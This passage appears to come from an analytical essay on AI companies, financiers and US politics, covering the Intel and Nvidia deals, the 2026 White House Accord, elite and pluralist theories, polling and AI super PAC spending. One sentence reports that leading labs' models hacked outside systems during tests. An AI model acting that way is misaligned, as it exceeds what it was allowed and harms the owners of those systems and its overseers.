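Unlike Xi, President Trump faces courts and elections, but he has also obtained large concessions from individual companies. On August 7, 2025, he demanded that Lip-Bu Tan, the chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, resign over his ties to Chinese companies. Tan met Trump four days later. By August 22, Intel had agreed to sell the government 433 million new shares, just under 10 percent of the company, for $8.9 billion. The government paid with federal awards that the previous administration had already promised to Intel.

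Trump later said that Tan had come in "wanting to keep his job." The government paid $20.47 a share when the market price was $24.80, a discount worth about $1.9 billion. Intel got concessions in return. The government gave up its rights to reclaim $2.2 billion of earlier grants or share in the profits from them, took no board seat, and promised to vote with the board on most matters.

Intel had lost nearly $19 billion in 2024 and badly needed money, so its position was closer to RBS's in 2008 than to HSBC's. By the end of 2025, after SoftBank and Nvidia had also invested, its shares traded at about $37. By McChesney's share-price test, the deal does not look like extraction, although existing shareholders might have gained even more if the government had simply paid the grants.

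Whether the government or Nvidia seems to have the upper hand over chip exports to China depends heavily on the starting point. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with US export rules. In April 2025, the government began requiring a license for it, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to hand over 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in exchange for licenses. Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent. In December, he offered to let Nvidia sell a much stronger chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers for a 25 percent share.

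| Chip | Before the government acted | Terms offered in 2025 | Likelier reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Nvidia could sell it in China without paying | License, for 15 percent of revenue | Toll on an existing business |
| H200 | Export rules kept it out of China | License, for 25 percent of revenue | Purchase of a new permission |

How to interpret the H20 deal depends on why officials imposed the April restriction. If they thought the chip was dangerous, Nvidia bought an exemption from a security rule, but if they mainly wanted something to bargain with, it paid for access to the Chinese market. Their willingness to accept 15 percent makes the security explanation harder to believe, since the payment did not make the chip less useful to the Chinese military. The arrangement raised little money at first. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025,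 partly because Chinese officials had discouraged companies from buying them.

The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a 2018 law forbids fees for export licenses, so the companies had good grounds to sue, as Sidak advised. But if a court had struck down the payment, the government could still have refused the license on security grounds. In January 2026, the administration reduced the legal risk by charging the 25 percent as an import tariff on chips shipped through the United States to other countries.

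The government received the gains in both cases, whereas McChesney's theory is mainly about money for politicians. Trump could claim political credit for the deals, but on the public record they look more like Vernon's obsolescing bargain than a milker bill.

### The White House Accord

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies on September 29, 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google admitted that their models had hacked outside systems during tests. AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) notes that more than 20 countries had called for mandatory testing of advanced models eight days earlier, but that the United States had not joined them. The accord is voluntary and under 400 words long. It calls for internal controls, teams to oversee them, an outside auditor and review by a committee of each company's board, and says it may later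 make sense to turn these steps into law.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, wrote that Trump "extracted" the agreement, but reports on its drafting suggest otherwise. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, summarizes accounts from Semafor and Politico that Mark Zuckerberg came up with the idea after talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner, and sent around a draft before the White House lunch. Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support, and he and administration officials helped shape the text. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch, but neither company signed. If Trump had been using all his leverage, he probably would not have let two of the three largest cloud companies decline.

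The signatories gave up fairly little. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that some of the steps were things the companies already did or had promised. Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework." But Trump said the executives had also agreed to give more money to schools near data centers or take steps to reduce energy costs, which would cost the companies something.

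The government gave up little that it already had. Trump had revoked President Biden's AI order in January 2025, and the review of new models that he created in June 2026 was voluntary, as PPC Land reported. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had welcomed the June order, according to Fortune (2026). In September, Trump offered mostly restraint, promising on the day of the signing never to "stifle the growth" of the technology.

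Whether the companies won depends on what would have happened without the accord. If Trump would otherwise have supported binding rules, they avoided those rules by making promises that required little of them. They accepted a small new burden if he would have done nothing. His long opposition to such rules makes it more likely that he would have done nothing, but public anger about the hacking could have changed his mind. An earlier White House draft that included penalties would be strong evidence that the companies had avoided stricter terms.

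On December 3, the administration's task force met the six companies and published dates for their promises. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
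| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene independent directors to check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

The dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could hire one on December 31 and meet its own deadline before anyone had examined a model. The White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, also says only that the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet.

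The government has more leverage than the accord's text suggests. Andrew Ferguson, whose FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, attended the December meeting. No public evidence shows that he connected the investigations to the accord, but both companies had reason to stay on good terms with him. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer, asked AFP who would punish companies that broke their promises, but he also thought they could not simply ignore a voluntary code while demands for regulation were growing.

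### Bargains that suit both sides

A president and a few executives can reach a deal that benefits all of them while people outside the negotiation lose. McChesney's 2002 article gives the example of a government that lets milk producers fix prices. The producers earn more, the politicians collect donations, and people who buy milk pay for both through higher prices.

*The Politics of Property Rights* (2003), by Stephen Haber, Armando Razo and Noel Maurer, describes how politicians and favored investors depended on each other across Mexico's economy under Porfirio Díaz, who ruled from the 1870s to 1911. Díaz was strong enough to seize investors' property, so they needed a reason to trust him. His government protected a favored group of bankers and industrialists from competition, and powerful politicians shared the profits, often as company directors. Those politicians then had their own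 reasons to stop Díaz from breaking the bargain. Investment grew, but outsiders found it hard to start a bank or get a loan. The state and the financiers protected each other's income, so asking which had the upper hand would miss how the system worked.

The H200 terms are similar in some ways. The US government collects 25% of the revenue from Nvidia's H200 sales to China and Nvidia keeps the rest, so both do better than they would under a ban. If the chips help the Chinese military, the harm falls on the public. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, warned after the H20 deal that revenue sharing would encourage the government to approve sales it should refuse. Supporters of the exports reply that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, in which case the public could also benefit.

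Public ownership creates a similar conflict of interest. The government profits when Intel wins customers, but it also sets tariffs and awards subsidies that affect Intel's competitors. Proposed government stakes in OpenAI and its rivals would give officials who write safety rules a financial reason to keep them light. Taxpayers would share in any profits and in the risks that lighter rules allowed.

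Even China's campaign was more than a contest between the state and private wealth. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Ant's investors included a private equity firm co-founded by a grandson of Jiang Zemin, the former president. Stopping the share offering deprived both Ma and politically connected families of a large profit. If Xi saw those families as rivals, as the newspaper's sources suggested, he was using state power partly against other members of the political elite.

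## The view that rivalry and voters limit elite power

Pluralists think that rich and powerful people disagree too often to govern as a group. In their account, many organized interests compete over policy, different ones win on different issues, and politicians who ignore the public risk losing their seats. If pluralists are right, ties between financiers and AI companies matter less than they seem to, because people who own shares in each other's companies can still want opposite laws.

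### Dahl's case against a ruling elite

Robert Dahl, who wanted to test theories of a ruling elite against actual decisions, also argued in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958) that believers could defend the theory in a way no evidence could refute. If the big banks lose a fight over a law, for example, someone who thinks bankers run the country can reply that the bankers with real power stayed out of it. If those bankers lose too, the believer can say that others behind them hold the real power. Domhoff objects that Dahl's demand for test cases turned a dispute about who had power into one about research methods.

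Dahl also distinguished a group's potential for control from its potential for unity. Banks, venture firms and hyperscalers could probably get almost any economic law they all wanted, but if they split over a law, much of their money and effort would cancel out.

In *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl studied decisions in New Haven, Connecticut, on urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations. He found that different people led in each area, and that hardly anyone besides the mayor had much influence in more than one. Domhoff later reexamined the records and concluded that business leaders and Yale had shaped the redevelopment plans more than Dahl thought. City governments also do not make decisions such as whether to rescue banks, so New Haven is a weak guide to national economic policy.

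The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in "Two Faces of Power" (1962) that a group can also win by keeping a proposal from coming up for decision, and that a study of decisions will miss those victories. The investors' veto that Fred Block described would work this way.

### Executives who stopped acting together

Mark Mizruchi, a sociologist at the University of Michigan, started out in Mills's tradition but came to think that the group Mills described had since broken apart. He argued this in *The Fracturing of the American Corporate Elite* (2013) and summarized his argument in a 2021 Niskanen Center interview, *The Role of the Corporate Elite in Politics, with Mark Mizruchi*.

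After the Second World War, the heads of a few hundred large American companies knew each other from schools, clubs and boards. They worked out common positions in groups such as the Committee for Economic Development, which executives and academics founded in 1942. Unions were strong and most Americans trusted the federal government, so executives accepted some regulation, taxes and collective bargaining. In the 1970s, under pressure from inflation, foreign competition and new regulators, they allied with more conservative businesses and won cuts in taxes and regulation.

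Mizruchi thinks this success removed their reason to stay organized. A wave of hostile takeovers then made it harder to organize. About a third of the 500 largest companies disappeared in the 1980s, and executives who might lose their jobs within months had little time for common causes.

His main evidence is that large companies failed to act together when they needed to. The 1986 tax reform closed many corporate tax breaks, and a Reagan administration official thought business could have won if each company had not been defending its own. In the early 1990s, many large companies wanted health care reform because insuring workers had become expensive, but they could not unite to push a plan through.

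The boards of large US companies have also become less connected. In "Who Killed the Inner Circle?" (2016), Johan Chu and Gerald Davis found that the average large US company shared directors with about seven others in 2000 and five in 2010. The number of companies with more than 20 such ties fell from 62 to one. Executives who sat on several boards, the group Michael Useem had studied, became much rarer.

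Domhoff disagrees that the elite has fractured. He compares his account with Mizruchi's on taxes, health care and trade between 1990 and 2010, and argues that corporate dominance continued. In *Fractured?*, Mizruchi responds to a more recent critic, Andrew Collins, and finds Collins's evidence insufficient. Scholars had not reached a consensus when *The Collective Organization of America's Business Leaders* (2023) reviewed the debate. The question is hard to settle partly because companies can share fewer directors and still agree, and a company that cannot organize an industry can still win favors for itself.

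Mizruchi thinks the fracturing is bad for the public because the older elite supported moderate policies that its successors are too divided and short-sighted to support. If AI put many people out of work, a divided elite might be less able to block higher taxes, but it would also be less likely to propose a compromise.

### Quiet politics and public politics

*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011) argues that business does best on issues that few voters follow. Culpepper studied rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Takeovers can eliminate thousands of jobs, but the rules are technical, and most politicians left them to managers and officials. Culpepper thought managers got their way mainly through lobbying skill and legislators' deference to their expertise, not through donations. Their advantage shrinks as ordinary voters follow an issue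 more closely.

The number of voters who care strongly about a bill can matter more than the number who oppose it. In a hypothetical district of 300,000 voters, 70 percent oppose a bill that would help AI companies and 30 percent support it. The companies' support is worth 5,000 votes at the next election to a legislator who backs the bill. If one voter in 100 on each side would reward or punish the legislator over it, backing the bill loses 2,100 votes and gains 900, a net loss of 1,200 that the companies' support more than offsets. If one voter in ten would do so, the net loss is 12,000, and the legislator should oppose the bill. With opinion still split 70 to 30, the net loss equals the companies' 5,000 votes when about one voter in 24 cares that much.

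Most AI issues have a part that voters are likely to notice and a part that they are likely to miss.

| Subject | Public | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | Whether to build one nearby | How a utility divides the cost of new power lines among its customers |
| Jobs | Layoffs, and help for people who lose work | How quickly companies may deduct the cost of chips from taxable profits |
| Safety | Whether anyone tests powerful models | Who qualifies as an auditor, and what counts as passing |
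| Finance | Whether taxpayers rescue a large borrower | How much capital an insurer must hold against data center loans |
| Trade | Whether China gets advanced chips | The performance limit above which a chip needs a license |

Many of the rules that matter most to lenders get little public attention, so under Culpepper's theory financiers would have more influence over those rules than over a publicly contested rescue.

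Some evidence suggests that public attention helps to defeat even united companies. American Affairs describes a study by Mark Smith of more than 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, took a position. The Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. Voters often care about the same issues that unite business, which gives politicians a reason to resist companies' demands.

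Companies can also win public fights. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) reviews several Swiss referendums, including two in which voters approved stricter rules on executive pay and limits on immigration despite opposition from business groups. But voters rejected a national inheritance tax after the same groups presented it as a threat to small family firms and newspapers repeated the argument. Opponents of a tax on AI profits could make a similar argument about small businesses that use AI.

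Public anger also falls more heavily on some companies than on others. After the financial crisis, Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary imposed heavy taxes on foreign banks but kept its agreements with German carmakers, whose factories were central to its plans for growth. An American government under similar pressure might act against the financiers of AI but not the developers.

### Disputes among AI companies and financiers

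AI developers and their investors openly disagree about regulation. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the super PAC Leading the Future, funded by Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, wants a single national framework that overrides state laws, and that it campaigns against lawmakers who want tougher rules. Anthropic limited its own political contribution to policy education. It also endorsed California's AI transparency law in September 2025, weeks after OpenAI had urged the state to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead. But the bill Anthropic later circulated in Congress would also have overridden some state rules, so the gap is narrower than these positions suggest.

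The dispute over selling chips to China divides companies with close financial ties. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has called US export controls a failure. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Two months later, Anthropic's Dario Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's biggest customers, supported a bill that would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia opposed the bill, and Congress left it out of the annual defense bill in December 2025.

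Amodei's criticism is good evidence that a large investment does not necessarily secure political agreement. The outcome supports the pluralist view less, because Nvidia got its way against an important developer and two hyperscalers. But Nvidia had lost a few months earlier, when the government began requiring export licenses for the H20.

Banks are fighting technology firms over stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. A law passed in July 2025 bars stablecoin issuers from paying interest on the tokens. It also requires large listed companies outside finance, such as Amazon or Meta, to get unanimous approval from a committee of senior officials before issuing their own. Bank trade groups then asked Congress to stop crypto exchanges from paying rewards to token holders, because customers might move their deposits out of banks. The exchange Coinbase,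 an early investment of Andreessen Horowitz, objected. In January 2026 it withdrew support for a broader crypto bill, partly over limits on rewards, and the Senate Banking Committee postponed its vote. Bankers and venture investors both belong to the financial elite, but here one group's gain would come largely at the other's expense.

Private credit firms have conflicting interests in AI. Software companies are among their largest groups of borrowers, and AI may let those companies' customers do without them. In February 2026, after Anthropic released new tools for legal and other office work, shares in software companies fell sharply, as did shares in Blue Owl, Ares and other firms that lend to them. Blue Owl also has a majority stake in Meta's Hyperion data center, so the demand for AI that would make Hyperion a success could bankrupt some of the firm's borrowers. Apollo had already cut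 the share of software in its direct lending funds by nearly half during 2025. These lenders have reasons to want AI to succeed but also to grow more slowly, though so far the conflict has shown more in their investments than in their lobbying.

### What Americans think, and how much they care

Most Americans expect AI to destroy jobs and want more regulation of it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the clearest published wording. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) report polls from just before the midterm elections.

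| Poll (all 2026) | Adults | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June 16–July 19 | 1,320 | Has the government done "too little," "too much" or about the right amount to regulate AI? | Too little 68%, about right 22%, too much 8% |
| Same poll | 1,320 | Oppose or support new data centers "in your area"? | Oppose 61%, neither 25%, support 14% |
| Same poll | 1,320 | What effect will AI have on employment and jobs over the next 10 years? | Negative 58%, equal 23%, positive 12% |
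| AP-NORC, reported by Labow, September 24–28 | 2,140 | Is AI developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too quickly 64%, about right 25%, too slowly 8% |
| ABC News, October 9–13 | 2,545 | Is AI good or bad for society? | Bad 57%, good 42% |
| Same poll | 2,545 | How high is the risk that AI will eliminate many jobs? | High risk 65% |

The margins of error are between 2 and 3.5 percentage points. In another October survey, 76 percent of 2,980 adults thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, including 86 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*). None of these questions mentioned a downside of regulation, such as slower growth or more expensive services. Support might be lower if pollsters asked people to accept one.

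Fewer people fear for their own jobs. In Annenberg's February and March poll, 29 percent of adults, or about four in ten of those who were working, worried that AI could cost them their job or some of their hours. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27 percent of workers polled by Gallup worried that technology in general could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier.

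Opinion has moved fastest on data centers. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that opposition to building one locally rose from 32 percent in December 2025 to 58 percent in September 2026. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that Gallup found 70 percent opposed in May. In Annenberg's polls, opposition rose 12 points in four months, while views on regulation and on AI's overall effect hardly changed.

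However, few voters yet treat AI as a leading issue. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1 percent of voters ranked AI first on a list of issues and another 3 percent ranked it second. Boudreau reports that 16 percent of Americans named AI as a priority for the president and Congress, up from 7 percent in December, but 60 percent named inflation and the cost of living. Her figures are higher partly because people could name several priorities. In the hypothetical district, 4 percent of voters would be just short of the tipping point, though people who care about AI may not base their vote on it.

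Electricity bills could connect the two concerns. In the September survey, the most common worry about data centers, named by 44 percent, was that they would use too much energy and raise utility costs.

Voters also need a party that offers them what they want. In the October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll (2026), 26 percent trusted Democrats more on AI, 19 percent trusted Republicans more and 49 percent trusted neither. Voters who trust neither party on AI have little reason to switch, although a party that took a popular position early might win some of them over.

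### Shared interests and short attention

Rivals who fight over chips or stablecoins may still agree about taxes. Managers of venture, private equity and real estate funds all pay the lower capital gains rate on much of their carried interest, which is their share of clients' profits. Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden each called for ending this tax break, but by the end of 2025 Congress had only narrowed it. A special tax on AI profits would hurt Nvidia, Anthropic and the investors in both. But companies with a shared interest can still lose on taxes if each is busy defending its own exemption, as the 1986 tax reform shows.

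A rescue could unite these rivals more easily, since banks lend to private credit funds and losses at one can spread to the other. They might argue about its terms, but none would gain much from having no rescue.

Competition among rich groups also does little for people none of them represents. E. E. Schattschneider wrote in *The Semisovereign People* (1960) that the heavenly chorus of pluralism sang with "a strong upper-class accent." In the stablecoin dispute, banks and Coinbase checked each other, but call center workers who feared losing their jobs to AI had no comparable ally.

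She would have to rely on voters, whose attention often fades before officials settle the details. In July 2010, after the 2008 financial crisis, Congress banned banks from most speculative trading on their own account. Regulators did not finish the rule until December 2013, and they loosened it in 2019 and 2020, when few people were still following it. The ban survived, so the public kept part of what it had won. The White House Accord could follow a similar course. Trump and the executives announced it in front of television cameras, but the companies will write their minimum internal standards largely out of public view.

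Companies can also calm the public with a concession that leaves the rest of their plans intact. Chalfant (2026), in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*, reports that support for statewide bans on new data centers softened if companies promised to pay the related electricity costs and reduce local environmental harm. Such a promise would help residents but would not address jobs or market power.

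Culpepper worries that public attention is becoming a weaker check because people no longer follow the same news. Politicians have less to fear from voters who have each heard about a different scandal. Data centers may be an exception, because households see higher electricity costs on their monthly bills, whatever news they follow.

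## Does money buy AI policy?

People who believe industries capture their regulators would expect AI companies and their investors to get the laws they pay for, while pluralists would expect rival donors and angry voters to stop them. Political scientists have tested both predictions on older industries, and the 2026 midterm elections, the first in which AI investors spent heavily, provide some evidence about AI.

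### Whose opinions become law

In "Testing Theories of American Politics" (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page gathered 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, each about a proposed change in federal policy. They checked whether the government made the change within four years. For each question, they estimated support among middle-income people and among affluent people (those around the 90th percentile of income). They also recorded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups.

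Gilens and Page found that the government adopted a policy change about 18 percent of the time when a fifth of affluent people supported it, and about 45 percent of the time when four-fifths did. The positions of interest groups also made a clear difference. But once Gilens and Page controlled for both, middle-income opinion had almost no effect, and the chance of adoption stayed near 30 percent whether few or most middle-income people were in favor. Many news reports concluded that the United States was an oligarchy.

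Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reexamined the same questions in "When Do the Rich Win?" (2017). Majorities of the middle and the affluent agreed on 1,594 of them, about 90 percent. Those cases cannot show whose opinion counted, because both groups won or lost together. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle 47 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. The gap between the two groups was also rarely large, averaging about 11 percentage points.

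This reply weakens the claim of oligarchy, but it does not show that people have equal influence. If the top tenth of earners wins about half of its disagreements with middle-income people, each of its members has far more influence than an ordinary voter.

Both sides also studied the wrong income group for a question about AI policy. A household at the 90th percentile earned about $146,000 in 2012, which is closer to the income of two late-career schoolteachers than to that of someone who runs a private credit fund. And the data include only proposals that pollsters thought worth asking about, which leaves out technical questions such as how much capital an insurer should hold against data center loans.

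### What donors and lobbyists get

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested directly whether donors get more access to Congress in "Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials" (2016). An advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members about a bill to ban a chemical. All the members had given money to political campaigns. The group told about a third of the offices, chosen at random, that the members were local donors, and told the rest that they were local constituents.

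A member of Congress or a chief of staff was available for 12.5 percent of the supposed donors' meetings and 2.4 percent of the constituents'. Because selection was random, the gap is hard to explain by anything except the word "donor." But the percentages represent only about eight offices in the donor group and three in the constituent group, so the true ratio could be well above or below five to one. The experiment measured only access to meetings, so it could not show whether anyone changed a vote.

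Studies have mostly found little evidence that campaign contributions change how legislators vote. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 of these studies in "Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" (2003). In about three-quarters, contributions had no statistically significant effect on votes, or had an effect in the unexpected direction. They also pointed out that companies give very little compared with what federal policy is worth to them, which would be odd if donations reliably bought laws. In AI, for example, the industry's super PACs spent about one dollar on the midterms for every $8,600 that companies borrowed for advanced computing in the first ten months of 2026.

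Lobbying involves more money than campaign giving, and one study links it to riskier mortgage lending. In "A Fistful of Dollars" (2012), Deniz Igan, Prachi Mishra and Thierry Tressel matched US mortgage lenders to lobbying records. Before the 2008 crisis, lenders that lobbied on mortgage rules made larger loans relative to borrowers' incomes, sold more of those loans to investors, and expanded faster. Borrowers later defaulted more often in the areas where these lenders had grown most. These lenders' shares fell further than others' during the crisis and rose more when the government announced its rescue.

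Igan and her co-authors thought this pattern fitted lenders that lobbied to protect risky business or expected special treatment if it failed. But lenders that underestimated the risk would also have opposed tighter rules and lent too much. In that case, their optimism would have caused both the lobbying and the risky lending, and banning the lobbying would not have made them careful.

### The crypto industry's model

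AI investors borrowed their election strategy from the cryptocurrency industry, which relied mainly on super PACs. These are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Coinbase, Ripple and Andreessen Horowitz supplied most of the money for the largest crypto super PAC, Fairshake. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the plan was to build a huge fund, punish candidates who opposed the rules crypto companies wanted, and spend on allies in both parties. Fairshake's ads rarely mentioned crypto, which few voters cared about.

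In 2024, crypto super PACs spent $132.9 million on races for 67 House and Senate seats, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). They spent the most, $40.1 million, to defeat Sherrod Brown of Ohio, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, and he lost. They also spent about $10 million each to help two other Democrats, Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, who won. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said afterward that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career."

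Eight months later, Congress passed the GENIUS Act, the stablecoin law whose ban on interest payments the banks and Coinbase have been fighting over. The Senate vote was 68 to 30, with support from 50 Republicans and 18 Democrats, including Slotkin and Gallego. The bill needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so it could not have passed without Democratic votes.

The money may well have helped, but crypto companies had other advantages. Trump had campaigned as their ally, his party controlled both chambers, and many legislators thought stablecoins needed some kind of rules. Gallego was also one of nine Democrats who held up the bill in May 2025 until its sponsors agreed to changes, which would be surprising if the money had bought his vote.

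Brown ran again in Ohio's 2026 special election and won, even though crypto super PACs spent $64 million against him, about $24 million more than in 2024. He had lost in 2024 by less than four points in a state that Trump carried by eleven, so the national mood may explain both results better than the money does. But the opponents and the size of the electorate had also changed, and nobody can say how Brown would have done in either year without the crypto spending.

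### Who paid for the AI super PACs

AI money came from two networks that wanted different laws. Leading the Future, which favors a single, light national framework, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, also donated.

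Public First started a few months later to oppose it and to support stronger safeguards. Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who runs the group, told the Associated Press that it had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic contributed $20 million. Anthropic barred the group from spending its gift on elections, but a group that can pay for research and publicity with a restricted gift has more of its other money left for campaigns. Sledge reports that Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money.

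Each network runs one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans, so it can advertise to each party's voters through a group that appears to share their loyalties. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. By White's count, $50.2 million of that helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans. Crypto groups spent $170.5 million, favoring Republicans overall.

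The two networks sometimes backed opposing candidates. In Florida's 25th District, Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent about $260,000 on the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, while the Republican arm of Public First, the network that wants tougher rules, spent about $857,000 on his opponent. Moskowitz won.

### The New York primary

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a law on advanced AI. In June 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future had promised to stop him. Reports of what each side spent differ considerably, mainly because they include different groups and were compiled on different dates.

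*A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) gave figures from six days before the vote, when a lot of advertising was still to come, while Sataua and Sledge wrote after the primary. A fourth figure follows from White's numbers. The Ohio, Nebraska and New York races together drew $105.6 million of crypto and AI money, and subtracting about $64 million for Ohio and $14 million for Nebraska leaves some $27 million for New York.

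| Amount | Whose spending | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $7.6 million against Bores | Leading the Future, to mid-June | Brown and colleagues |
| Over $10 million for Bores | Groups that Anthropic partly funds, to mid-June | Brown and colleagues |
| Over $8.1 million against, about $15 million for | Leading the Future and Public First, whole primary | Sataua |
| $21.3 million for and against | The same two networks | Sledge |
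| About $27 million | All crypto and AI super PACs | Worked out from White |
| Over $40 million | All outside groups, whatever their interest | Sataua |

Most of the gap between Sataua's $23 million for the two networks and the $27 million for all tech groups probably comes from Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor who had pledged about $3.5 million for Bores. Sataua's total for the two networks is nearly $2 million higher than Sledge's, most likely because one of them counted allied groups that the other left out. The $40 million includes money from groups with no particular interest in AI.

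Bores lost, although the AI money on his side was nearly double the money against him. The winner was Micah Lasher, another state legislator (CBS News, *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12*). Lasher had also supported the RAISE Act and campaigned on AI safety, and Carson had said before the vote, "We win either way." Leading the Future's $8.1 million may therefore have made almost no difference to the seat's next vote on AI.

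Bores's rivals also attacked him over the money his supporters spent. Jack Schlossberg, another candidate, told Bores that he was caught in a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic. A candidate who campaigns against corporate influence will find it awkward to explain help from another corporation. The $15 million didn't necessarily hurt Bores, though, since he might have done worse without it.

### November's losses

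Both networks became much more cautious after New York. They had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but when Sledge analyzed the records in late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending for the year had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future still had $34 million. Campaign finance researchers told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centers.

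In the biggest exception, two super PACs spent $4.8 million, by Sataua's figures, to support Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina. Other counts run from about $4.1 million to $4.5 million. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" in ads and won by more than four points. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reported that Democrats took control of Congress that night. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side with crypto or AI money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with a clear winner.

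The industries' own scorecards looked far better. A spokesman for Fairshake claimed victory in 86 of its 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by how close they were:

| Fairshake's candidate | Races | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Clear or likely favorite | 74 | 74 |
| In a competitive race | 18 | 10 |
| All | 92 | 84 |

A group that backed only the 74 favorites would have had a perfect record without changing any result. The overall win rate of 91 percent is therefore almost useless for judging Fairshake's power over elections, and its 10 wins in 18 close races are about what one would expect from chance.

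Donors did better in primaries. White, in *Election results*, calculated that crypto and AI donors got the result they wanted in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, with 72 percent of the money spent on the winning side. Many of those contests were one-sided too, but other research also suggests that money has more effect in primaries. In 2018, Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising, and their best estimate was that these had zero effect on whom people chose in general elections. They found effects more often in primaries, where voters cannot simply pick their own party and often know little about the candidates.

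The number of AI supporters among defeated Republicans is not enough to show that supporting AI lost them their seats. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored members of Congress on AI and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it was published were AI "boosters." Judging whether boosters were more likely to lose also requires the share of boosters among Republicans who kept similar seats. If 85 percent of all House Republicans in close races were boosters, we would expect about 13 of any 15 losers to be boosters, even if no voter cared about AI. Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans with money from either AI network lost, which suggests that party mattered more than AI policy.

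Both sides spent heavily in the midterms, so the elections were not a simple contest between money and voters. Newsweek reports that Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on ads against data centers, well over the $79 million that AI super PACs spent in total.

### Forty of 41 local votes

Ballot measures are better evidence of what voters thought about data centers, because voters decided the issue without a candidate or party label attached. On November 3, communities in ten states voted on 41 measures, and the more restrictive side won 40 of them, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Five towns there, including Piqua and Urbana, banned all data centers, and four others, including Defiance and Sunbury, banned any that use over 25 megawatts. One Wisconsin community will require voter approval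 for any development that costs more than $450 million. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

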